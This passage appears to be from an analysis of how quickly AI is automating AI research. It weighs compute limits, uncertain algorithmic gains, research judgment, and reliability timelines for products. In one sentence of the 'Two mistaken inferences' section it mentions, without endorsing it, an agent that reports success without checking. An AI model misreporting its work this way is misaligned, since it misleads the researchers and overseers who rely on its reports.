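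Compute could also become scarcer. Epoch AI points out that the top labs still own less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can keep growing by taking a larger share. Once they have most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Researchers who are ten times as fast would then spend more of their time waiting for experiments. If half of a project's time was already spent waiting for compute, making the rest ten times as fast would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

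The share of progress that comes from algorithms is very uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of algorithmic progress by close to a factor of ten. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data, or from a few methods that help only in very large training runs. Agents can test ideas in small models with little compute, but this is of limited use if the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only at full scale.

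Research judgment may also become more of a limit. So far, people at Anthropic have supplied it while AI has done more and more of the other work. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to supply its own, and recent models have improved little at choosing between research proposals. IFP, an American policy think tank, concludes that rapid progress toward fully automated AI research has empirical support, but that how much acceleration would result is less well understood.

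These objections don't make the November forecast unreasonable. They mostly concern how long the acceleration will last, and METR measured that acceleration after many people had expected the same limits to prevent it. The objections justify wide ranges like those from August, but they give little reason to expect progress to return to its old pace soon.

### Two mistaken inferences

An agent that often fails can still be very useful for experiments, where the researcher throws away what didn't work. Outages and faulty AI-written features therefore don't show that automated research is far off. Anthropic's models improved at about twice the old rate in the same year that the company shipped the bug that kept deleting Claude Code's reasoning. A product failure is evidence about research only if its cause also affects experiments. For example, an agent that breaks a payment system because it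 misunderstands ten-year-old code may still do well on a new script, but one that reports success without checking will mislead researchers too.

Fast AI research does not show that AI has solved software engineering. METR's estimate comes from benchmarks with clear answers, and progress on those can double while people keep reviewing releases, answering alarms and deciding what a product should do. Among the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, coding agents raised the amount of code far more than the amount of finished work. Anthropic could improve its models twice as fast without changing that result if review and specification still took people as long.

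In the longer run, though, fast research does affect production, because it brings better models sooner. Each additional nine of reliability takes about a year at the current pace, by the rough estimate based on Ord's model. If research speed doubled again and time horizons doubled twice as often, each nine would take about six months. A product that needs 99.9% reliability would then lag the 50% level by about a year and a half, down from almost three years. AI would still take over research first, but companies would have less time to prepare for agents that can run their products.
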